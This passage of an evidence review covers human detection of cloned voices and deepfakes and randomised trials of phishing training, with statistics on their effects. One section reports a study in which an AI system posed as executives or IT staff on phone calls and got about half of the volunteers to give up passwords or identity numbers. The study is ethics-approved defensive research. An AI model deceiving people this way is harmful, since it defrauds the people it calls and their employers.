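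| Test | Listeners | Fakes recognised | Real recordings recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, one synthetic speaker per language | 529 | 73% | – |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones of 220 people | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong, all 138 systems | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | Some of the same players | 61.3% | – |
| Gohsen and colleagues, clones of four newsreaders | 30 | 63% | 70% |

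The fakes in the older tests were easier to recognise. In the 2026 game, players recognised about 75% of fakes from one older type of system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a criminal to use. The game mixed old systems with new ones, so its steady overall figure of about 72% does not show the decline. Mai's synthesiser predates the current commercial services, and the service that Barrington and colleagues used has had at least a year and a half to improve since they published. Barrington's figure of 60.8% is more likely to be too high for today's clones than too low.

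Some smaller studies report results below chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 short openings of scam calls, half of them read by AI voices. Their accuracy was 37.5%, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The paper also reports a d′ close to zero, although accuracy that far below 50% should give a clearly negative one. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers, both men, so the result may depend on how natural those men sounded. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the synthetic parts of recordings and also did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they apparently heard a difference without recognising that the speech was synthetic.

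Few of these tests reproduce the sound quality of a telephone call. Barrington and colleagues used clean, full-range recordings, and Gohsen and colleagues used uncompressed ones. A telephone carries a narrower range of sound, which probably removes some traces of synthesis and some of the detail that makes a real voice recognisable. Listeners can also attribute anything odd to a bad line.

### Faked video

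The results for recorded video are just as mixed. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged clips that AI had altered or generated and were right 75.3% of the time. But many of those clips had obvious changes of style, which a criminal imitating a finance director would avoid. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 participants judged real videos more accurately than deepfakes.

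Fake political speeches seem to be easier to recognise. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. Barrington and colleagues put the accuracy in these experiments at 80% or more, and note that people did worse with the sound alone than with the full video. But most viewers know how a famous politician speaks and what he or she is likely to say. Groh and colleagues found that the fakes were harder to spot with synthetic speech than with a voice actor.

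Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, report that criminals already use real-time deepfakes in meetings, but their paper proposes detection software and doesn't test people. Controlled evidence on live video is much weaker than the evidence on recorded clips. Live fakes have less computing time for each frame, which should make them easier to spot, but meeting software compresses the picture and people expect it to freeze or blur. The Arup case also shows that a fake may not need to respond to the employee to be convincing.

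*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people could tell both AI-generated faces and AI-generated voices from real ones better than chance, but that skill at one did not carry over to the other. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that an employee who is good at spotting fake faces is also good at spotting fake voices.

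### When an AI system makes the call

Fraud depends on what people do during a call, whether or not they recognise the voice as synthetic. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that held telephone conversations without human help. They recruited 240 people, who each played a secretary at an invented company and received three calls from the system, two of them harmless. In the third, the caller posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get a direct telephone number, a password or a social security number.

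Overall, 52% gave up the information. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before. The study's count of failed calls gives these results:

| Instructions before the calls | Share who gave up sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 77% |
| Don't disclose sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
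| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 38% |
| A video stressing caution and saying that telephone fraudsters had already attacked the company | 33% |

Giving examples coincided with a fall of 20 percentage points. The further fall, from 38% to 33%, represents only three people and could easily be chance. The results suggest that a clear list of what not to tell callers helps more than a general sense of danger. The callers used stock voices, so nobody had to recognise a clone. Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

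The researchers used role-play for ethical reasons. All the company data were fictitious, and the university's ethics board approved the project. The volunteers had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. They did not know during the calls that the caller was an AI system, but the researchers explained everything afterwards. The researchers also made the names and telephone numbers they had collected unreadable.

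Role-play probably makes people more willing to talk, because volunteers playing a secretary don't risk losing a job and, being paid, may see helpfulness as part of the role. However, the volunteers had watched instructions just before the calls, while an employee may have taken a course ten months earlier. The study had no group that received calls from human fraudsters, so it can't show whether the AI was more or less persuasive than a person. About 68% of participants found the conversations realistic, and the language model behind them dates from 2023, so a current system should sound better.

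Evidence from employers' own staff is scarcer. Verizon's figures on simulated telephone and text campaigns don't show whether any of the campaigns used a cloned voice. A company that sells simulated deepfake calls can count how many employees fail, but it can't tell whether the cloned voice made them more likely to fail unless it also makes some of the same calls in an ordinary voice.

### Whether people can learn to spot fakes

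Short lessons have produced small gains at best. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their listeners before the test, while the others wrote about the uses of synthetic speech. The average gain from the examples was 3.84%, according to The Decoder's *Deepfake speech is getting too good, fooling a quarter of listeners*.

Practice with immediate feedback gave similar results in the online game. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% for people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20 rounds. Even this four-point gain may overstate the benefit of practice, because most players gave up early and those who carried on may have been better from the start.

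*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after 12 minutes of listening to labelled human and AI voices. For the best clones, d′, a measure of how well listeners tell the two apart, rose from 0.27 to 0.34. For an unbiased listener, that means accuracy rose from about 55% to 57%, and the increase could have been due to chance. However, recordings of brain activity showed a new difference between responses to human and AI speech, so longer training might teach people to use cues they already pick up.

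The clear change was that listeners answered "AI" more readily. That may have been sensible in the experiment, where two-thirds of the sentences were synthetic. In an office where nearly every caller is genuine, the same shift would mostly produce false alarms.

A warning can also lead people to suspect genuine videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told people that at least one of the five videos they were about to see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, barely more than the 20% expected if everyone had chosen one video at random. Nearly half selected more than one video, although only one was fake.

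Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes a more favourable result, in which short messages about how well AI imitates regional accents made listeners less likely to assume that a voice was human. The listeners became more suspicious, but this does not by itself show that they got better at telling human and AI voices apart.

Training people to spot deepfakes need not make them distrust real media. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five kinds of short lesson about deepfake images. Written and visual guides improved detection, and no lesson measurably reduced people's ability to recognise real images, either immediately or in a later session. The statistical tests were inconclusive, so a small rise in distrust remains possible. The findings also may not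 apply to cloned voices, because people can keep looking at an image while they check it but hear live speech only once.

Reviews of the wider research reach cautious conclusions. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) found mixed results from attempts to improve detection. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy with faces reached 62.2% in experiments designed to raise it. If that were the rate for both real and fake calls, an employee who receives one fake in every 10,000 calls would raise about 6,000 false alarms for each fake caught. The voice experiments also tested people within minutes of the lesson, so they can't show whether the small gains last until the next annual course.

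### From the laboratory to the office

Most experiments tell people to look for fakes, which makes them perform better than they would at work. Viewers in the five-video experiment who weren't warned were no more likely to notice anything unusual when one video was a deepfake than when none was. In *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, students watched a faked video of an instructor without knowing it, and none of their comments suggested that they suspected manipulation. They rated the fake as more authentic than the original. Employees who have taken a course on deepfakes fall between warned and unwarned participants, since they know that fakes exist but aren't thinking about them when the telephone rings.

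Being busy probably makes people worse at recognising fakes, although the one direct test found little effect. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge clips while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% without the extra task, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a drop of several percentage points. The extra task was also light, and participants knew they were looking for fakes, whereas a payments clerk busy entering transfers might not think about the voice at all.

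People should find it harder to question a call they are expecting, like the one that followed the first message at Fideuram. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the instructions, the listeners' mood and the labels on recordings, and found no overall effect on detection. But a label on a recording is a much weaker cue than a lawyer calling at the time the chief executive had mentioned.

People tend to be harder to fool with a cloned voice when they know the real speaker. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), listeners accepted a synthetic copy of a famous speaker as the real person in only 20% of answers, a lower share than for less familiar voices. The pilot study *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026) found that listeners responded faster to people they knew and gave those voices lower similarity scores, perhaps because they noticed finer details. The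 Ferrari executive who exposed an impostor with a personal question had first sensed that something was wrong with the call, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*.

This advantage may be shrinking, because the 2021 copies were much cruder than today's. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) reports that 102 people recognised a professor's cloned voice only 37% of the time. Gohsen and colleagues describe the voice as familiar, but about two-thirds of the largest group of participants did not know it, so the figure is weak evidence about familiar voices. Fideuram's chairman knew the real lawyer and was still convinced. Many employees also know their chief executive's voice only from speeches and company videos.

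Employees have two further advantages over listeners in experiments, because a fraudulent call usually lasts longer than a five-second clip and they can ask the caller questions. They also have more to lose, which should make them more careful about a payment but may make them less willing to challenge someone who sounds like their boss.

### What would settle the question

The effect of familiarity will be the easiest to measure. In August 2026 the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced a study in which members of the public will compare genuine recordings of the actor with a licensed AI copy. The study should show how well people recognise a good clone of a voice they have heard for years, but it won't show whether they would notice one unprompted.

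To test whether employees can recognise a cloned voice at work, several banks would have to telephone their own payments staff. One group would get a routine payment request from a manager they know, a second would get the same request from a clone of that manager's voice, and a third would get it from an unfamiliar voice using the manager's name. The manager would have to agree to the cloning, and the bank would tell staff months ahead that such exercises take place, block the payments automatically and punish nobody. Repeating the experiment in video meetings would provide the missing evidence on live faked video.

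The banks should record how often employees question the caller or insist on a callback, both when the voice is cloned and when the manager is genuine. If 20% of employees challenged the real manager and 35% challenged the clone, the banks would need about 140 calls of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Each employee should receive only one call, because after the first they would be listening for fakes, as volunteers in a laboratory do.

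## What controlled trials of awareness training have found

Researchers have run randomised trials of phishing training, giving it to some employees and not others. Five of the main trials covered about 53,000 people between 2011 and 2025. Most found little or no benefit, and one found that training made things worse.

### Why a comparison group is needed

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared ten simulated phishing emails at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would see its click rate fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Tóth and colleagues recorded a smaller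 fall, from 8.5% to 4.2%.

A comparison group deals with this problem because trained and untrained employees receive the same emails. Employees also have to be assigned to training at random, which avoids the bias that Hydari and colleagues had to correct for statistically. In a randomised trial, the organisers decide before sending the first email which employees will see a training page if they click.

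Employees can drop out of a trial or be left out of its analysis. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing studies publish the flow diagram used in medical trials, which shows how many people the researchers assigned to each group and how many they analysed. Without one, readers may not notice that a department dropped out halfway through.

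### The San Diego trial

The trial covered 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and finance staff, over eight months in 2023. The employer randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month. It also varied the order of the emails within each group, so that one unusually tempting email couldn't distort the comparison.

Employees in the untrained group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Two of these groups got general material, and two got a version that explained the warning signs in the email they had just clicked.

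Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of untrained employees clicked, compared with about 12% of those in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). A small benefit is therefore much more likely than none. The four kinds of training page produced almost the same average click rate.

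The results for individual emails varied more. In this table, the figures for trained staff are averages of the four groups.

| Story in the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
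| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by two-thirds but hardly changed clicks on the vacation email, which fooled the most people. Click rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between emails, while training changed them by about three at most.

The same data allowed a test of annual training. Employees had to retake an online course 365 days after they last took it, so in any month some had just finished it and others had taken it almost a year before. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every extra 30 days since the course, a change that could easily be chance. If the course protected people until they forgot it, the odds should have risen. The confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out any large benefit from having taken the course recently.

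This part of the study was not randomised and had no group that had never taken the course, so it can't rule out a permanent effect. Such an effect seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months of training.

In a typical exercise, about 10% of employees clicked and reached a training page, but 56% clicked at least once during the eight months. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth, so avoiding one email was a poor sign that someone didn't need training.

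Over half of the sessions on training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24%. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although script-blocking software may explain some of those. Employees were about as likely to complete a page on later visits as on their first, so they weren't simply tired of the exercises.

In the interactive groups, employees who had completed an exercise had 19% lower odds than the others of clicking later. This could mean that the exercise works, or that careful people are more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean slightly towards the first explanation, because employees who completed a page of plain advice did no better than those who did not. But completing the advice page only required clicking a button at the bottom, whereas the exercise required an answer to every question. Employees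 who finished the exercise may therefore have been more careful than those who completed the advice page.

Employees who completed several advice pages did worse later. The pages may not be the cause, because only people who keep clicking can complete several of them.

### The fintech trial

Rozema and Davis tested compulsory courses at a US financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned staff to a course of videos and a quiz, the same course followed by interactive exercises, or no course until after the phishing test. Within three months of the training, each employee received one of 19 simulated phishing emails.

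| Group | Employees | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course before the test | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Overall, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difficulty of the email mattered much more, with click rates of 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

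Rozema and Davis say their results confirm that current training is ineffective. That is too strong a conclusion because the untrained group was so small. The firm needed most employees to complete their annual training for compliance, so it let only a few hundred wait. The standard error of the difference between trained and untrained staff is:

√(0.098 × 0.902 / 462 + 0.105 × 0.895 / 12,049) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

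Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.8 points. The true effect of training could be anything from a click rate 2.1 points lower to one 3.5 points higher, a range that includes the 1.7-point reduction found in the San Diego study. If training did lower clicking by 1.7 points, a trial of this design would detect the effect less than one time in four. With the same employees split into three equal groups, the chance of detecting it would have been about 80%.

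The comparison between the two courses is much more precise because each group had about 6,000 people. The added exercises could not plausibly have lowered the click rate by more than about 1.3 percentage points. This makes it less likely that San Diego's interactive exercises would have worked well if everyone had finished them, although those exercises, unlike the fintech firm's, appeared straight after a mistake.

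Trained staff seemed to do better with hard emails. Rozema and Davis report a p-value of 0.014 for the interaction between training and difficulty, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time if training worked equally well on all emails. They call this result not significant, although it is below the usual 5% threshold.

The effect of training was nine to ten percentage points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. Trained staff did no better overall, so they must have done worse on some of the easier emails. If training had the same effect on medium emails as on easy ones, it raised clicks on easy emails by about four points and lowered clicks on hard ones by about five. Only about 170 untrained employees would have received a hard email, so five points represents eight or nine people.

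There is no obvious reason why a course would make people click more on crude phishing emails, and in the San Diego trial training gave almost no protection against the most tempting email. The result is still worth testing again with a few thousand untrained staff, because a convincing fraud against a bank would count as a hard email.

In an early poster on the research, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced "Training has an impact!" on the basis of about 4,000 employees, and said that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%. In the full results, the group given exercises reported about 11% more often than the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. The poster was therefore too early a basis for a bank to buy exercises.

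The full paper also does not explain why its statistical tests appear to cover about 12,100 people, some 400 fewer than the 12,511 it describes. A flow diagram would account for the difference.

### Trials that found harm, and a trial of reminders

Researchers had known for a decade that employees might not read training pages. *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), by Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, describes a trial with 1,359 employees of an organisation based in Washington, DC. The researchers sent three phishing emails over seven months in 2011, and 60% of recipients clicked on the first, which was about a change to their timecard. Those who clicked were divided into five groups. Four saw training pages that stressed either the harm phishing could do to the employee or colleagues, or the harm they could avoid. The fifth saw only a short notice that the email was a phishing attempt.

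Among employees who had clicked on the first email, 34% of the trained group clicked on the second, compared with 36% of the untrained group. Only 173 untrained employees had clicked on the first email, so the trial could not rule out a benefit of ten percentage points. When employees clicked on the third email, they kept the training page open for a median of 27 to 38 seconds, depending on the version, although reading it properly took more than a minute. After clicking on an earlier email, some had closed the page immediately because they feared it was part of the attack.

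The 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues found that training did harm. Half of its 14,733 participants saw a training page after entering a password or enabling a harmful attachment. Each half received about 59,000 emails. The trained half clicked 3,593 times (6.1%), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (5.2%). The trained half also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

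Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete responses. Among those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The responses can't show whether this feeling caused the extra clicks. The training was also voluntary, so the result may not apply to a course that people have to finish.

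In the same experiment, the company also put warnings at the top of some emails, and these worked much better. Short and detailed warnings each cut clicks by about two-thirds. The benefit would probably be smaller in normal use, because the company put the warnings only on its own simulated emails and employees may have learned to connect them with the exercise.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested which part of embedded training has an effect. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company. Some employees who entered their login details on a fake page saw a training page immediately. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The comparison group got no feedback on its mistakes.

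| What employees got after failing | Employees who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Link to the training page the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

The warning emails worked at least as well as the training page, although they taught nothing about phishing. Almost all interviewees who had failed at least two tests said they hadn't gone through the training material, usually because they lacked time or already knew why they had failed. The researchers conclude that training works mainly by reminding people of the threat.

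The trial supports this less firmly than it seems. The warning emails also threatened employees with consequences and notified their managers, so fear may have mattered as much as the reminder. The difference between the training page and no training comes largely from people who failed all three tests: about ten in the untrained group and one in the trained group. Compulsory training showed no benefit for people who failed twice, but only about 20 people in the warning-email group did.

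If reminders are what matters, their effect should fade as the gap between emails grows. The trials fit this pattern fairly well.

| Trial | Typical gap between emails | Effect of embedded training |
|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | About two weeks | Fewer repeat failures, but no significant change in clicks |
| Ho and colleagues | About a month | Click rate 1.7 points lower |
| Lain and colleagues, 2022 | About two months | Click rate 0.9 points higher |
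| Caputo and colleagues | Three to four months | No significant change |

Four trials at different employers are too few to establish the pattern, and a two-month gap doesn't explain why training would do harm. An employer could test the idea cheaply by sending some staff a short reminder every two weeks and others every quarter.

### What employees know and what they do

Reviews of training often look much more favourable than these trials, partly because many of the studies they include measured knowledge. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies. Overall, trained people did 0.75 standard deviations better than untrained people (d = 0.75), a fairly large benefit.

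The effect size (d) was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, but only 0.36 for behaviour in studies that compared separate groups, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Some of the behaviour studies relied on what people said they did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. No training method did significantly better than the others.

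A standard formula turns d into an odds ratio, which makes the figure easier to compare with the trials:

Natural logarithm of the odds ratio = π × d / √3

If 10% of untrained employees click, a d of 0.36 means that about 5.5% of trained employees do. At the ends of the confidence interval, that figure would be 11.6% or 2.5%, so training could do anything from slight harm to cutting clicks by three-quarters. Prümmer and colleagues nonetheless see "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour".

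The San Diego result is equivalent to a d of only about 0.06. The meta-analysis used a literature search from August 2023, so it does not include the San Diego trial, the fintech trial or the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues. Adding them would probably lower its estimate of the effect on behaviour.

Interviews in the 2024 trial also point to a gap between knowledge and behaviour. Some employees who had fallen for all three emails could already list the warning signs, so another lesson on those signs would have taught them nothing new. They blamed the volume of email and their habit of clicking.

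### What a small reduction is worth

An attacker who needs one stolen password can write to many employees at once. If training lowers the click rate from 10% to 8.3%, a reduction of the size found in San Diego, and each employee decides independently, the chance that at least one of 50 employees clicks is about 99.5% without training (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) and 98.7% with it (1 − 0.917⁵⁰).

| Employees targeted | Chance of at least one click without training | With training |
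|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

With 50 targets, training hardly changes the attacker's chance of getting at least one click. Even cutting each employee's click rate by two-thirds, as Lain and colleagues found email warnings did, would leave that chance at about 82%. These figures assume that employees decide independently. In practice, one may warn the others or report the email, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

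Training reduces the expected number of clicks among the 50 from five to about four. This is useful if each click means one more infected computer for the security team to clean, but much less useful if one stolen password is enough to open the customer database.

### How supporters of training reply

Supporters of training object that clicks are a poor measure of harm. Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security, cited by Sophos, makes this criticism of the San Diego trial, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ if the measure were entering a password or running an attachment. The choice of measure did matter in the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, where employees who saw only the training page clicked about as often as the untrained group, but fewer of them repeatedly gave away their login details.

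Not all supporters agree. John Wilson, a researcher at the security company Fortra, argues in the company's *Best funded companies open most phishing attachments* that the click rate is the most important measure because a single click can compromise a firm. If Wilson is right, a reduction of 1.7 points matters little, since at least one of 50 targeted employees at a firm would still almost certainly click.

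Other supporters of training care more about reporting than clicking. The trials provide little evidence that training increases reporting, but they don't rule out a useful effect. In the fintech trial, 9.7% of trained employees reported the email against 8.9% of the others, and the true difference could be as large as 3.5 percentage points in favour of training. Caputo and colleagues found no increase in reporting. In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, offering some employees a box of chocolates for a correct report made no measurable difference. The San Diego trial did not study reporting.

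Another reply is that better programmes exist. Proofpoint, whose platform UC San Diego Health used, accepts that recent large trials found "almost zero efficacy" for annual training and phishing programmes, and asks when such programmes work best. Ho and colleagues could not rule out that very different methods, such as live one-to-one teaching, would do much better.

One alternative is to send feedback to everyone after a simulation, including those who didn't click. University of South Florida (2025) describes three large experiments and says the researchers recommend this approach. Dezhi Yin, one of the researchers, says employees learn better when everyone gets the explanation. The researchers also think catching people at the moment of failure can make them defensive. *Timing of feedback after phishing simulations* (2024) describes a randomised experiment that tested immediate feedback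 for those who fail, delayed feedback for everyone, and the two combined.

Giving feedback to everyone would reach the 90% of employees who did not see San Diego's training pages in a given month. In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, delayed training worked about as well as immediate training, so employers may lose little by waiting. Before paying for a new programme, a bank should still compare it with a short reminder email, which costs almost nothing.

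Supporters can also say that the trials underestimate training because the comparison groups had already had some. Caputo and colleagues, Lain and colleagues and Ho and colleagues all ran their trials at employers that trained all staff every year, so they measured what embedded training adds to an existing programme. The fintech firm's untrained group took no course before the test, but many of them had probably taken one in earlier years. None of these trials shows how people who had never heard of phishing would behave, though few bank employees are that unfamiliar with it.

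Finally, even a small reduction in clicks may justify the cost of training. If a bank's 10,000 employees each receive five real phishing emails a year that get past the filters, a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower would prevent 850 clicks. Simulations and training pages that cost $250,000 a year would then pay for themselves if the average click costs the bank at least $294. The average could be that high because, although most clicks cost little, a few are very expensive.

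The same calculation is less favourable to annual training. A one-hour course for 10,000 people costs $600,000 in working time at $60 an hour, and the San Diego data show no sign that recent training reduces clicks. A bank that must run the course could shorten it as far as the rules allow.

### What the trials have not measured

None of the five trials tested whether training prevents payment fraud. The researchers recorded whether employees clicked links, submitted passwords, opened attachments or reported emails, but not whether they entered a transfer, changed a supplier's bank details or skipped a callback. The trials also tested only email, so they can't show whether training helps someone who receives a telephone call in the chief executive's voice. Most of the simulated emails were general enough to send to hundreds or thousands of people, unlike the messages that deceived Fideuram's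 chairman.

The trials also did not measure real losses at banks. The fintech trial took place in the financial sector, but it did not compare fraud losses between groups, and its 462 untrained employees would have been far too few to detect a difference. Researchers would have to compare whole banks. If 1% of banks suffered a large payment fraud each year and training lowered this to 0.8%, detecting the difference reliably within a year would take about 35,000 banks in each group, far more than any such trial could recruit.

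In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) talk with three specialists about, among other topics, the need for meaningful ways to judge whether phishing training works. For payment fraud, completed callbacks would be a better measure than clicks. If training raised the share of staff who make the callback from 75% to 85%, about 250 test requests in each group would be enough to detect the increase.
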